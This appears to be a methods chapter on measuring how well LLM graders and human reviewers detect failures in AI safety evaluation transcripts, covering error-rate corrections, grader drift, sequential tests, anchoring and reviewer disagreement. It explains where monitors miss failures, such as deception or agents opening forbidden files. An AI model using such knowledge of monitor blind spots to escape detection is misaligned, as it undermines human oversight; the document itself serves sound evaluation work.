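OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last one. They are better suited to this than to measuring absolute rates, because false alarms largely cancel when two models are compared. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the true difference in their rates is the difference in flag rates divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Reporting absolute rates to four decimal places suggests much more precision than the unknown grader errors allow.

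### Negative estimates

The correction gives a negative failure rate whenever the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, which can happen by chance. In the worked example, the grader flags about 2.5% of clean transcripts, but a validation set of 350 clean transcripts might contain 15 false alarms instead of the expected nine. With a sensitivity of 72%, the estimated failure rate would then be −0.4%. The estimate would be negative for about 3% of validation sets of this size, and for about 10% of sets with only 100 clean transcripts.

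Lee, Zeng and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. A team that does this should always report the interval too, because an estimate of zero is not evidence that the model never fails. In the example with 15 false alarms, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.4%, which includes the true rate of 2.23%, so the team should say that the flags are consistent with any failure rate in that range. It should also report the raw flag rate, the uncorrected negative estimate, and the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

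Negative values are also worth keeping because replacing them with zero makes the average too high when a team combines estimates from several evaluations.

An estimate far below zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The validation set probably contains clean transcripts that are harder to judge than those in the new set, as in the last row of the table for the deception monitor. The team should then replace the validation set's error rates with ones measured on the transcripts it wants to assess.

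Even one confirmed failure shows that the set's failure rate isn't zero, so it makes sense to read the flagged transcripts before reporting an estimate of zero. Once people have read all of them, the team no longer needs the specificity and can divide the number of confirmed failures by the sensitivity. In the worked example, this gives 160 / 0.717, or 223 failures. This estimate can't be negative. If the sensitivity came from 50 failures in an earlier evaluation, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the full correction.

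The estimate is that precise only if the grader catches the same share of failures in both sets. If the 50 earlier failures were mostly ones that a similar grader had found, the measured sensitivity might be 90% instead of 72%. The team would then estimate a failure rate of 1.8% and wrongly conclude that the model was below the 2% limit.

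## When the grader's accuracy changes over time

A correction that uses error rates from an earlier evaluation goes wrong if those rates have changed since. Suppose the team in the worked example tests another model, which also fails in 2.23% of runs, but the grader's specificity has slipped from 97.5% to 96.5%. False alarms rise from 240 to 342, and flags rise from 400 to 502. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

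(0.0502 − 0.0245) / 0.693 = 3.7%.

The team would report that failures were two-thirds more common in the new model, even though both models fail equally often. A ten-point fall in sensitivity alone would cause a smaller error, lowering the corrected rate only to 1.9%.

### Four kinds of change

The model under test may fail more or less often, or it may start producing new kinds of output. Someone may change the grader, or people may change their minds about what counts as a failure. These changes affect the four measures of the grader differently.

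| What changes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the failure rate | same | same | changes | changes |
| The kinds of output | may change | may change | may change | may change |
| Only the grader's threshold | changes | changes | changes | same |
| The grader's model or prompt | may change | may change | may change | may change |
| The human criterion | may change | may change | may change | may change |

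A change in the failure rate affects a grader's calibration as well as its precision. If the failure rate in the worked example rose to 10%, the share of failures among transcripts scored 0.5 to 0.8 would rise from 20% to 55%, and the share in the top band from 60% to 88%. Both shares would then match the scores reasonably well, so a badly calibrated grader would look well calibrated.

New kinds of output can change a grader's error rates even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of short clean transcripts and 6.5% of long ones. If a fifth of clean transcripts are long, its overall false-alarm rate is 2.5%. If the next model works for longer, so that two-fifths of its clean transcripts are long, the rate rises to 3.5%, which is the same one-percentage-point drop in specificity.

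Sensitivity can fall in a similar way when the mix of failures changes. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, tested a grader that flags transcripts whose written reasoning doesn't fit the final answer. It correctly classified 83% of cases where the reasoning was too thin to have produced the answer, but none of those where the reasoning contradicted itself. A grader's measured sensitivity is an average over kinds of failure like these, and the next model may produce them in different proportions.

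A threshold change is the easiest to handle because the scores stay the same. If the team lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, it could work out from the stored scores and existing labels that sensitivity would rise to 80%, while specificity would fall to 92% and precision to 18%. After a model or prompt change, the team has to measure everything again.

When humans change their criterion for failure, their labels change but the grader's verdicts stay the same. Suppose the team widens its definition of failure, and 50 unflagged transcripts that it had counted as clean now count as failures. The failure rate rises to 2.73% and the grader's sensitivity falls from 72% to 59%, although neither the model nor the grader has changed.

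### What each estimator assumes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues write that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased under distribution shift, but this holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They justify that assumption by noting that evaluators usually apply the same judge and prompt to the validation set and the new set. This keeps the grader the same, but the outputs can still change, as the example of longer transcripts shows.

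They also describe what must stay the same as in the validation set for four other estimators to work. The table below applies all five estimators to the worked example, using labels from the original 10,000 transcripts. In the first case, the failure rate rises to 10% and the grader's error rates stay the same. In the second, specificity falls by one percentage point and the failure rate stays at 2.23%.

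| Estimator | What must hold | Estimate when the true rate is 10% | Estimate after the slip (true rate 2.23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | Misses and false alarms cancel | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Old failure rate | The failure rate is unchanged | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between labels and verdicts is unchanged | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Old shares of failures among flagged and unflagged transcripts | Those shares are unchanged | 4.3% | 2.6% |
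| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | 10.0% | 3.7% |

After the grader's accuracy slips, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than the other two corrections because it counts each extra false alarm as about 1.4 failures. None of the five methods is right in both columns, and a team with only old labels can't tell from the flags alone which column applies. This is a good reason to collect at least some new labels, even when the old validation set is large.

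### How much graders differ between models and versions

Santano ran the same prompt on three grader models, using a benchmark of 60 labelled transcripts. Santano made most of these by editing real transcripts from one safety evaluation so that the reasoning and the answer disagreed. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two if the figures are for detecting any inconsistency at all.

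| Grader model | Precision | Sensitivity | Flags per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 74 |

An evaluator who replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 would see the flag rate double on the same transcripts. Haiku's flag rate would be the closest to the true rate, but only because its many false alarms happen to offset its misses. DeepSeek's low sensitivity may be partly a formatting problem, since it often failed to return a valid structured answer. The benchmark is small, and Santano used it to choose the final grader, so the figures for Opus probably overstate its accuracy slightly. Santano kept Opus as the grader for every model tested, so differences between those models could not come from a change of grader.

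Differences between versions of the same model can be large too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having successive versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals under the same prompt.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 specially chosen proposals, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a broader set. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and its separate lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad ones, so a team that only spot-checked the explanations might not have noticed the problem. The same model's scores were not this uniform when it graded code reviews.

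These were research proposals rather than safety transcripts, but the result matters for anyone who reads the highest-scoring cases. Of the 30% of proposals that scored highest, 37% changed between the two Qwen versions, 12 percentage points more than between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang could correct Qwen's average with a simple formula for converting old scores into new ones, but the formula explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

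The paper also compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 chosen proposals and by 0.73 on the broader set. The two models gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 12.5% of the chosen proposals and 33% of the others. The chosen proposals therefore understated the change, whereas they had overstated it for Gemma.

Changing a grader's prompt can shift its scores more than changing its model version. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges of chatbot responses and summaries. Changing the model raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade more strictly lowered them by as much as 0.23, and on one measure of summary quality, the original and stricter prompts produced identical scores only 26% of the time.

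### Fixed and fresh validation samples

A team can check for changes by rerunning the grader on a fixed set of human-labelled transcripts whenever the grader may have changed. Because the transcripts and labels stay the same, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the grader. Regrading takes no human time. But as the set ages, the grader may do well on it while failing on the outputs of newer models.

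The alternative is to label a fresh random sample in every round. The sample comes from the latest model's transcripts, so it can reveal grading errors on new kinds of output, but this method takes much more reading and each round's result is noisy.

Small changes in specificity need surprisingly large samples. If the old false-alarm rate is 2.5%, a one-sided 5% test needs about 1,700 transcripts known to be free of failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.5%. The sample size is

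n = [ (1.645 × √(0.025 × 0.975) + 0.84 × √(0.035 × 0.965)) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 1,700.

This assumes the old rate is known exactly. If it were estimated from a separate sample the same size as the new one, each sample would need about 3,600 clean transcripts. A fresh random sample of 400 transcripts contains only about 391 clean ones, which gives about a 30% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy.

Regrading the same transcripts with the new version can reduce these numbers, because the team can compare the two versions' verdicts on each transcript. If the new version repeats all the old false alarms and adds others, about 670 clean transcripts are enough. Five new false alarms and none removed would be good evidence of a change, because if additions and removals were equally likely, all five changes would be additions only 3% of the time. The saving disappears if the new version both adds and removes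 many false alarms.

Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes fewer transcripts, but they have to be known failures, which are much harder to find. With about 130 of them, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 72% to 62%. At a failure rate of 2.23%, the team would have to read about 5,900 random transcripts to find that many, so it makes sense to keep every confirmed failure from earlier rounds. The failures that reviewers found in random samples are the most valuable, because those that the old grader flagged tend to make its replacement look less sensitive by comparison.

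If the old version is still available, the team can check the new one with even less work by running both on all 10,000 transcripts and reading only those on which the verdicts differ. In the worked example, if the new version added 102 false alarms and changed nothing else, the team would read 102 transcripts. By labeling them, the team would learn exactly how many correct flags and false alarms the new version had gained or lost across the 10,000. It would not find failures that both versions missed.

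### Control charts and sequential tests

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a team tests for drift at the 5% significance level in each of 20 independent rounds, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the grader's accuracy never changes.

Factories have long used control charts for this. The team plots a measure for each round and investigates when it falls outside limits set in advance, usually three standard errors either side of the normal level. For the flag rate in the worked example, the limits are about 3.4% and 4.6%, so a jump to 5.02% would trigger an investigation. These limits allow only for sampling error. Flag rates also vary because evaluators test different models, so a team with enough past rounds should set the limits from the variation between those rounds.

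The flag rate alone can't show whether the jump came from a drop in specificity, because a real rise in the failure rate from 2.23% to 3.7% would also produce 502 flags. Reading some of the flagged transcripts helps, because 53% of them would be real failures if the failure rate had risen, compared with 32% if specificity had fallen. About 35 randomly chosen flags are enough to tell these two cases apart with the same test and power as before. If most of them are false alarms, regrading the fixed set shows whether the grader has changed or the new outputs are harder for it to grade.

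Control charts are slow to show small changes in noisy measures. If the team plotted the false-alarm rate among the 391 clean transcripts in each fresh sample, a rise to 3.5% would cross the upper limit in only about one round in ten. Charts that add up small deviations across rounds show such changes sooner.

A sequential test also accumulates evidence, but it lets the team check the result after every transcript without raising the risk of a false alarm. For the one-point slip, the team could start with a total of 1 and regrade clean transcripts drawn at random. The team multiplies the total by 1.4 (3.5% divided by 2.5%) each time the grader flags a transcript, and by 0.99 (96.5% divided by 97.5%) each time it doesn't. If the false-alarm rate is still 2.5%, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 and sets off a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate has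 risen to 3.5%, the total reaches 20 after roughly 1,700 transcripts on average, compared with about 450 if it has risen to 5%.

Li built a more flexible test on the same principle for companies whose judge may change without notice. In simulations on two datasets, for every five new items it graded, the judge regraded one from a fixed set of 200 human-labelled items. The test tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Li compared this test with an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation and with the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method that accumulates deviations.

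| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated significance test | 67% to 75% | not meaningful |
| Page–Hinkley | 3% to 8% | 8% to 40% |
| Li's sequential test | 3% | 83% to 97% |

The repeated test's detection rate isn't meaningful, because many of its alarms came before the judge had changed. The detection rate of Li's test depended heavily on the amount of regrading. With 50 fixed items and one regraded for every 20 new ones, it detected the change of model in only 7% of runs. Li also ran a test for falling quality in the system being judged. When the judge became much harsher and the fixed set was this small, that test usually raised its alarm first, and the method attributed the drop in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset. Seeing no change on a small fixed set is therefore weak evidence that the grader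 is stable.

The simulations used quality scores, which provide information on every item. When failures are rare, each item provides less information, so safety evaluators will usually need larger sets. Evaluators often know when they change the grader and can regrade the whole fixed set at once, so sequential tests are most useful for unannounced changes. Pinning a dated version of the model reduces the risk of such changes, although Zhang and Yang note that the underlying model may still change if a company serves the pinned version.

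### When people change their criteria

Using a fixed set assumes that the old labels are still right. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues described "criteria drift". People who graded language model outputs revised their criteria as they read, so the criteria depended partly on which outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues compared this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after seeing common errors and then regrade earlier work. They concluded that people may need to rethink their criteria or regrade whenever the outputs change.

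*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reported the same pattern. After seeing outputs, participants added criteria about formatting and readability, even if they had already written criteria based on their own expertise. The paper raised the question of whether this was a real change in standards or a reaction to those particular outputs. If reviewers have learned something about the failure, the team should relabel the old transcripts in its validation set. If they are reacting to one unusual batch, the new criterion may not suit the next batch.

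Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. Their judgments drifted and disagreed between rounds, and they still interpreted the answers differently after the researchers simplified the task. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps people derive scoring rules from the outputs instead of fixing them beforehand. The paper argues that discovering criteria this way isn't enough for scoring, because the final rules must cover every input and distinguish each score from the next.

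A change in the reviewers' criterion can distort the estimated failure rate within a single round. Suppose that, under the Neyman allocation, reviewers labelled two transcripts from the bottom band clean in the first week but would have called them failures by the end. The estimate would be 0.65 percentage points too low. The team should therefore finalize the rubric using transcripts outside the sample where possible. If the rubric changes during the review, reviewers should recheck earlier transcripts that the change could affect.

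### When to recalibrate, relabel or discard

If only the failure rate has moved, the team can keep the old sensitivity and specificity. It should replace the old precision, and it can adjust the failure share for each score band without new labels. Writing the odds of failure as p/(1 − p), the adjustment is

new odds in the band = old odds in the band × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

For the band from 0.5 to 0.8, the old odds are 0.25. A rise in the failure rate from 2.23% to 10% multiplies them by 4.9, which gives odds of 1.22, or the 55% probability mentioned earlier.

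If the grader has changed, the human labels are still valid, but the team should regrade the validation set and calculate new error rates before using the new version's flags. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for three problems in order. If most scores have collapsed onto one value, the team should not use the new version. If the ranking has changed by more than it does between runs of the same version, the team should rescore the old transcripts or keep the old grader. If the scores have only moved up or down together, recalibrating is enough. They tested this on about 50 items, enough to find a collapse or a large shift but far too few to detect a one-point drop in specificity. The safest way to compare models is to rescore both models' transcripts with the same grader version.

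If the outputs have changed, recalibrating on the old transcripts won't help, and the team needs labels from the new outputs. It should stop using the old transcripts to correct flag rates, but can still use them to check whether the grader itself has changed. If the outputs differ only in something measurable, such as transcript length, the team may be able to keep the old labels by correcting short and long transcripts separately.

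If the human criterion has changed, the transcripts are still useful but some labels are wrong. The team may not have to reread everything, because widening the definition of failure can only change the labels of clean transcripts, and narrowing it can only change the labels of failures. In a validation set of 350 clean transcripts and 50 failures, the team would need to reread only the 50 failures after narrowing the definition.

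## Choosing reviewers and allowing for their mistakes

The estimates so far have treated each human label as correct, apart from changes in what people count as a failure. But reviewers also overlook failures, and they sometimes see failures that are not there. If the reviewers in the worked example miss nothing but wrongly call 1% of clean transcripts failures, they will report a rate of

2.23% + 1% × 97.77% = 3.2%.

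By the same arithmetic, a model that truly failed in 1.5% of runs would appear to fail in 2.5% and would wrongly exceed the 2% limit. Missed failures matter much less because, at a true failure rate of 2.2%, there are 44 clean transcripts for every failure. Reviewers who overlooked 10% of those failures and made no other mistakes would report 2.0%.

Weighting doesn't help, because most of the false failures occur where the weights are largest. Among the 277 transcripts from the bottom score band in the Neyman sample, reviewers should expect about 1.4 real failures and 2.8 false ones. Each failure, real or false, adds 0.32 percentage points to the estimate.

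These mistakes also make the grader look worse than it is. Nearly all the false failures are in transcripts that the grader correctly left unflagged, so its measured sensitivity would fall from 72% to 51%. If the team knew its reviewers' error rates, which are hard to find out, it could apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the reviewers' labels instead of the grader's. Choi and colleagues also extend their framework to imperfect human labels.

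### Who should review

Trained contractors can usually establish facts, such as whether an agent opened a forbidden file. A team needs specialists to judge possible failures that require knowledge a rubric can't supply, such as whether an agent's unusual solution to a hacking puzzle was legitimate.

Written rules do not always prevent reviewers' mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Contractors should therefore pass a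 test on difficult cases before they start.

Specialists don't have to review every transcript. Beck reports in a dissertation that combining a language model's labels with non-expert adjudication substantially reduced the need for domain experts on the same kind of emissions data.

Even qualified reviewers may disagree on matters of judgement. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two annotators, one with expertise in safety and compliance, coded the same 100 observations and agreed on 76% of them. The panel of language models they were checking agreed with one annotator on 76% and with the other on 90%, so with only one annotator, its apparent accuracy would have depended heavily on which one the researchers chose. This is a good reason to use several raters for matters of judgement and to report how often they disagree.

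The researchers who designed the evaluation know best what the task was meant to test, but their hopes for a particular result could bias their labels. They are probably more useful for settling disputes than for labelling most of the sample.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which two reviewers give the same label, is misleading when failures are rare. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement expected by chance:

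κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 400 transcripts.

| Case | Both say failure | Only one says failure | Both say clean | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures, some overlap | 4 | 10 | 386 | 97.5% | 0.43 |
| Rare failures, no overlap | 0 | 18 | 382 | 95.5% | −0.02 |
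| Failures in half the transcripts | 195 | 10 | 195 | 97.5% | 0.95 |

In the first row, each reviewer calls nine transcripts (2.25%) failures. If they chose those nine at random, they would still agree on 0.0225² + 0.9775² = 95.6% of transcripts. They actually agree on 97.5%, so kappa is (97.5 − 95.6) / (100 − 95.6), or 0.43. In the second row, the reviewers never call the same transcript a failure, but their raw agreement is still above 95%.

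Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is also 0.43 in the first row. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of reviewers, even if some of them did not label every transcript. For graded scales, both measures have weighted versions that count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks model responses against a rubric of violations. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.76. Raw agreement was lower than in the first row above, but kappa was much higher because violations were more common.

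The choice of transcripts also affects both percent agreement and kappa. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had people check language-model judges on a set of hard cases and on a set with the natural mix of cases. The best judge agreed with them on 87.0% of the hard set (kappa 0.69) and 94.0% of the natural set (kappa 0.77). A team should therefore say which transcripts its agreement figure comes from.

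Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the reviewers in the first row had agreed on five failures instead of four, and each had still found nine, kappa would have been 0.55. It is best to report the counts as well. A high kappa does not show that the labels are right, because two reviewers can miss the same subtle failure.

### Whether reviewers should see the grader's verdict

A reviewer who sees the grader's flag and a confident explanation may read the transcript looking for confirmation. Psychologists call this pull toward a suggested answer anchoring. It is a particular problem when the labels will be used to measure the grader, because the grader is then partly being compared with its own output.

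Suppose reviewers in the worked example read all 10,000 transcripts with the grader's verdicts visible, accept a quarter of the 240 false alarms as real failures, and overlook half of the 63 failures the grader missed. The grader's precision would appear to be 55% instead of 40%, and its sensitivity 87% instead of 72%. The failure rate would appear to be 2.5%, which is close enough to the true 2.2% that it would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

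The main reason to show reviewers the grader's output is to save time. At 40 minutes each, 400 long transcripts take about 267 hours to read. If the grader pointed to the relevant messages and reviewers needed only five minutes per transcript, they would finish in about 33 hours. Dubois and colleagues note that reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. Without help, a reviewer may also miss the crucial command among 800 messages.

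Recent experiments show that seeing an AI's suggested labels can strongly influence human reviewers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in the main dataset, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4, a model from 2023. The majority label matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

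The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the unaided labels and 0.79 when compared with the assisted labels. Unaided workers marked one rare theme in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw suggestions marked it in 19. A similar change in a safety evaluation would multiply the reported failure rate by almost five.

Showing reviewers the suggestions also made them agree more. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found that the same annotators agreed much more, and used labels in different proportions, when correcting a language model's labels than when working alone. All of them worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the change. High agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same verdict is therefore poor evidence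 that they are right.

The evidence on whether suggestions save time is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues' workers were no faster with suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports a pilot in which 18 annotators marked events in videos. Assistance cut their average time by 23%, and their labels matched a human consensus about as well as without it. None of these studies used long agent transcripts, where the savings could be much greater. Suggestions may also have less influence on experts checking matters of fact, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge.

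The study by Beck and colleagues had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. People with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall but rejected more correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers rejected fewer wrong figures when they also had to supply the right ones. A review form that asks for a written justification only when the reviewer overrules the grader may similarly discourage overruling, so it should require equal work whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

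### The benchmark-flaw scanner study

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built transcript graders, which they call scanners, to find flaws in the tests themselves: answers that the agent could find, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result) and settled ambiguous cases by consensus.

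Reviewers worked without the scanners on the 770 transcripts used in development, but could see the scanners' output for the 742 in the final test. In both stages, they could also consult the benchmark's code, search the web and use a language model. The table shows the weighted kappa between the scanners and the human grades.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4, output hidden | GPT-5.4, output visible | Claude Sonnet 4.6, output hidden | Claude Sonnet 4.6, output visible |
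|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Guessable task | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Broken tools | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Agreement was higher in seven of the eight comparisons when reviewers could see the scanners' output. The researchers had tuned the scanners on the development set, where reviewers could not see the output, so agreement would normally be higher there. Anchoring could explain the difference, but the two stages also differed in their tasks, some of their benchmarks, and how the researchers chose transcripts. The scanners' measured sensitivity fell in five of the eight comparisons when reviewers could see the output, which anchoring alone would not predict.

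The reviewers clearly did not just copy the scanners, since they rejected 81 of the 133 transcripts that GPT-5.4 had flagged for access to the answer and found ten violations among the 200 it had not flagged. But Mohl and colleagues warn that the reviewers may have missed flaws too, and report that some verified flaws would have been difficult or impossible for them to find unaided. The test figures are useful evidence that the scanners find real flaws, but weaker evidence of how many they miss.

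### A queue that hides the verdict

Reviewers can guess a hidden score if, for example, they get a folder that contains only flagged transcripts. The team should therefore put flagged and unflagged transcripts in a single queue, in random order and in the same format. Under the Neyman allocation, that queue would have 78 flagged transcripts and 322 unflagged ones.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis by agents, checked its judge by having annotators review 450 answers, half of which the judge had marked correct, without seeing the judge's scores or reasons. They agreed with the judge on 419. The judge had accepted the answer in 22 of the 31 disagreements, so it was somewhat lenient. Splitting the sample evenly between accepted and rejected answers helps reviewers find both kinds of error efficiently, though the results still need weighting.

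Hiding which model produced the transcript can also help. Raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did not know the model, the experimental condition or the judge's scores. On average, the judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.29 points higher than work produced with Claude models, while the gap in the raters' scores was only 0.12 points.

Reviewers can get some of the benefit of cited passages without seeing the verdict if the grader lists the three passages most relevant to the rubric for every transcript, flagged or not. Reviewers who read only those passages will miss anything the grader overlooked, such as the slowed clock in METR's example, so they should also read a random sample of the transcripts in full.

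The team can also show the grader's verdict and evidence only after the reviewer has recorded a label, and only if the label and verdict disagree. In the Neyman sample, accurate reviewers would disagree with the grader on about 48 of the 400 transcripts. If those reviewers reconsidered their own labels, any change would be toward the grader's verdict. It is better for another person to decide after reading both explanations, without knowing which one came from the grader. The team should keep the original labels to measure how accurate the grader and the reviewers were on their own.

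### Second readings and adjudication

Reading more transcripts reduces random sampling error but does not correct for reviewers who consistently make the same kind of mistake. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that neither a larger sample nor a majority vote generally removes this bias. A vote helps when reviewers make mistakes independently, but not when they all misread the same rule.

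Suppose the team has time for 400 readings, and its reviewers wrongly call 1% of clean transcripts failures but catch every real failure. Each plan below uses Neyman allocation. For the plans with second readings, suppose also that the two readers make mistakes independently and that an adjudicator correctly settles their disagreements.

| Plan | Transcripts read | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
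|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read each transcript once | 400 | +0.98 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Read each transcript twice | about 198 | +0.01 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Read once, then reread every reported failure | about 360 | +0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Rereading the transcripts that the first reader marked as failures works best because there are few of them and they include all the false alarms. The second reader should not know the first reader's labels, so the team should mix in some transcripts that the first reader marked as clean.

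The last plan does not correct for missed failures. If reviewers miss 10% of failures, it gives a failure rate of about 2.0%. Reading everything twice becomes the better plan only when each reviewer misses roughly a fifth of failures or more. Before doing that, the team could reread the transcripts that reviewers labeled clean in the top score band. Of about 20 such transcripts, two or three would be real failures at a 10% miss rate. The team would also need to reread a random selection from the other bands, because otherwise it would correct only the missed failures that the grader had scored highly.

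Missed failures also raise the upper limit given by the rule of three. If reviewers catch a share s of failures, the limit after n clean transcripts is about 3/(n × s). For 300 clean transcripts and reviewers who catch 80% of failures, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, or from 96 to 120 possible failures among the 9,600 unflagged transcripts. Mohl and colleagues allowed for this when planning their study. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they needed about 59 clean transcripts from a perfect reviewer but about 75 from one who catches 80% of violations.

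### Hidden transcripts with known answers

A team can also test reviewers directly by adding transcripts with known labels to the queue. It should leave these transcripts out of the failure rate estimate.

Schroeder and colleagues hid two check questions among each worker's 20 excerpts, and workers failed 11.6% of them. They had chosen questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed, so the checks measured basic understanding rather than skill on hard cases. Planted transcripts should include hard cases, or reviewers will seem more reliable than they are.

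Realistic failures are hard to create deliberately. Mohl and colleagues gave models the correct solutions to create artificial violations for developing their scanners, but the models often ignored the solutions and attempted the task honestly. Telling a model to reveal that it had the answer made the violation easy to detect but much less realistic. Confirmed failures from earlier evaluations are better, provided reviewers haven't seen them before.

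Planted transcripts are good for finding a careless reviewer or a badly explained rule, but much less useful for measuring small error rates. With 30 planted failures, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, the team would need about 400 transcripts known to be clean.

### Treating the grader and the reviewer as two imperfect tests

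Sometimes nobody can supply labels that are certain to be correct. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can sometimes still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two groups with different rates of disease. Here the tests would be the grader and a human reviewer, and the groups could be two sets of tasks.

Let μ be the true failure rate in a group. Let a₁ and b₁ be the grader's false-alarm rate and sensitivity, and a₂ and b₂ the reviewer's. As Hanada and Futami set out, each group provides three equations:

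grader's flag rate = (1 − μ)a₁ + μb₁

reviewer's failure rate = (1 − μ)a₂ + μb₂

share that both call failures = (1 − μ)a₁a₂ + μb₁b₂

Two groups give six equations with six unknowns, which are the four error rates they share and a different value of μ for each group. The equations have a unique solution if both tests are better than chance. The groups must not be defined by the grader's own score, because the grader would then flag everything in one group and nothing in the other.

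The method makes two strong assumptions. Each test must have the same error rates in both groups, which won't hold if one set of tasks produces subtler failures. The tests' mistakes must also be independent among transcripts with the same true label, so that a reviewer is no more likely to miss a failure the grader missed than one it caught. Both assumptions are doubtful for transcripts. In particular, people and language models may overlook the same well-disguised failure.

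Suppose the reviewer finds the 160 failures that the grader flagged and misses the 63 that the grader missed. The model would treat the reviewer as perfect and the grader's sensitivity as 100%, and would estimate a failure rate of about 1.6%, the same as if the team had read only the flagged transcripts. Showing reviewers the grader's verdict makes such shared errors more likely, which is another reason to hide the verdict.

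Statisticians have extended the method to tests whose mistakes are related. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes several of these extensions, and the more flexible ones need three or more tests. With only two tests and two groups, the method uses all six equations, leaving none to check whether the mistakes are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that three or more repeated verdicts from one grader on each item can be enough if the verdicts are independent. Since repeated runs tend to share mistakes, the paper also develops a model for correlated verdicts.

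All these models are less reliable when failures are rare. A random sample of 400 transcripts would contain about nine failures, and the grader and a good reviewer might both find six of them. That is too few cases to estimate six unknowns. A team with a sample of that size would learn more by having an expert carefully reread the reported failures and some of the clean transcripts.
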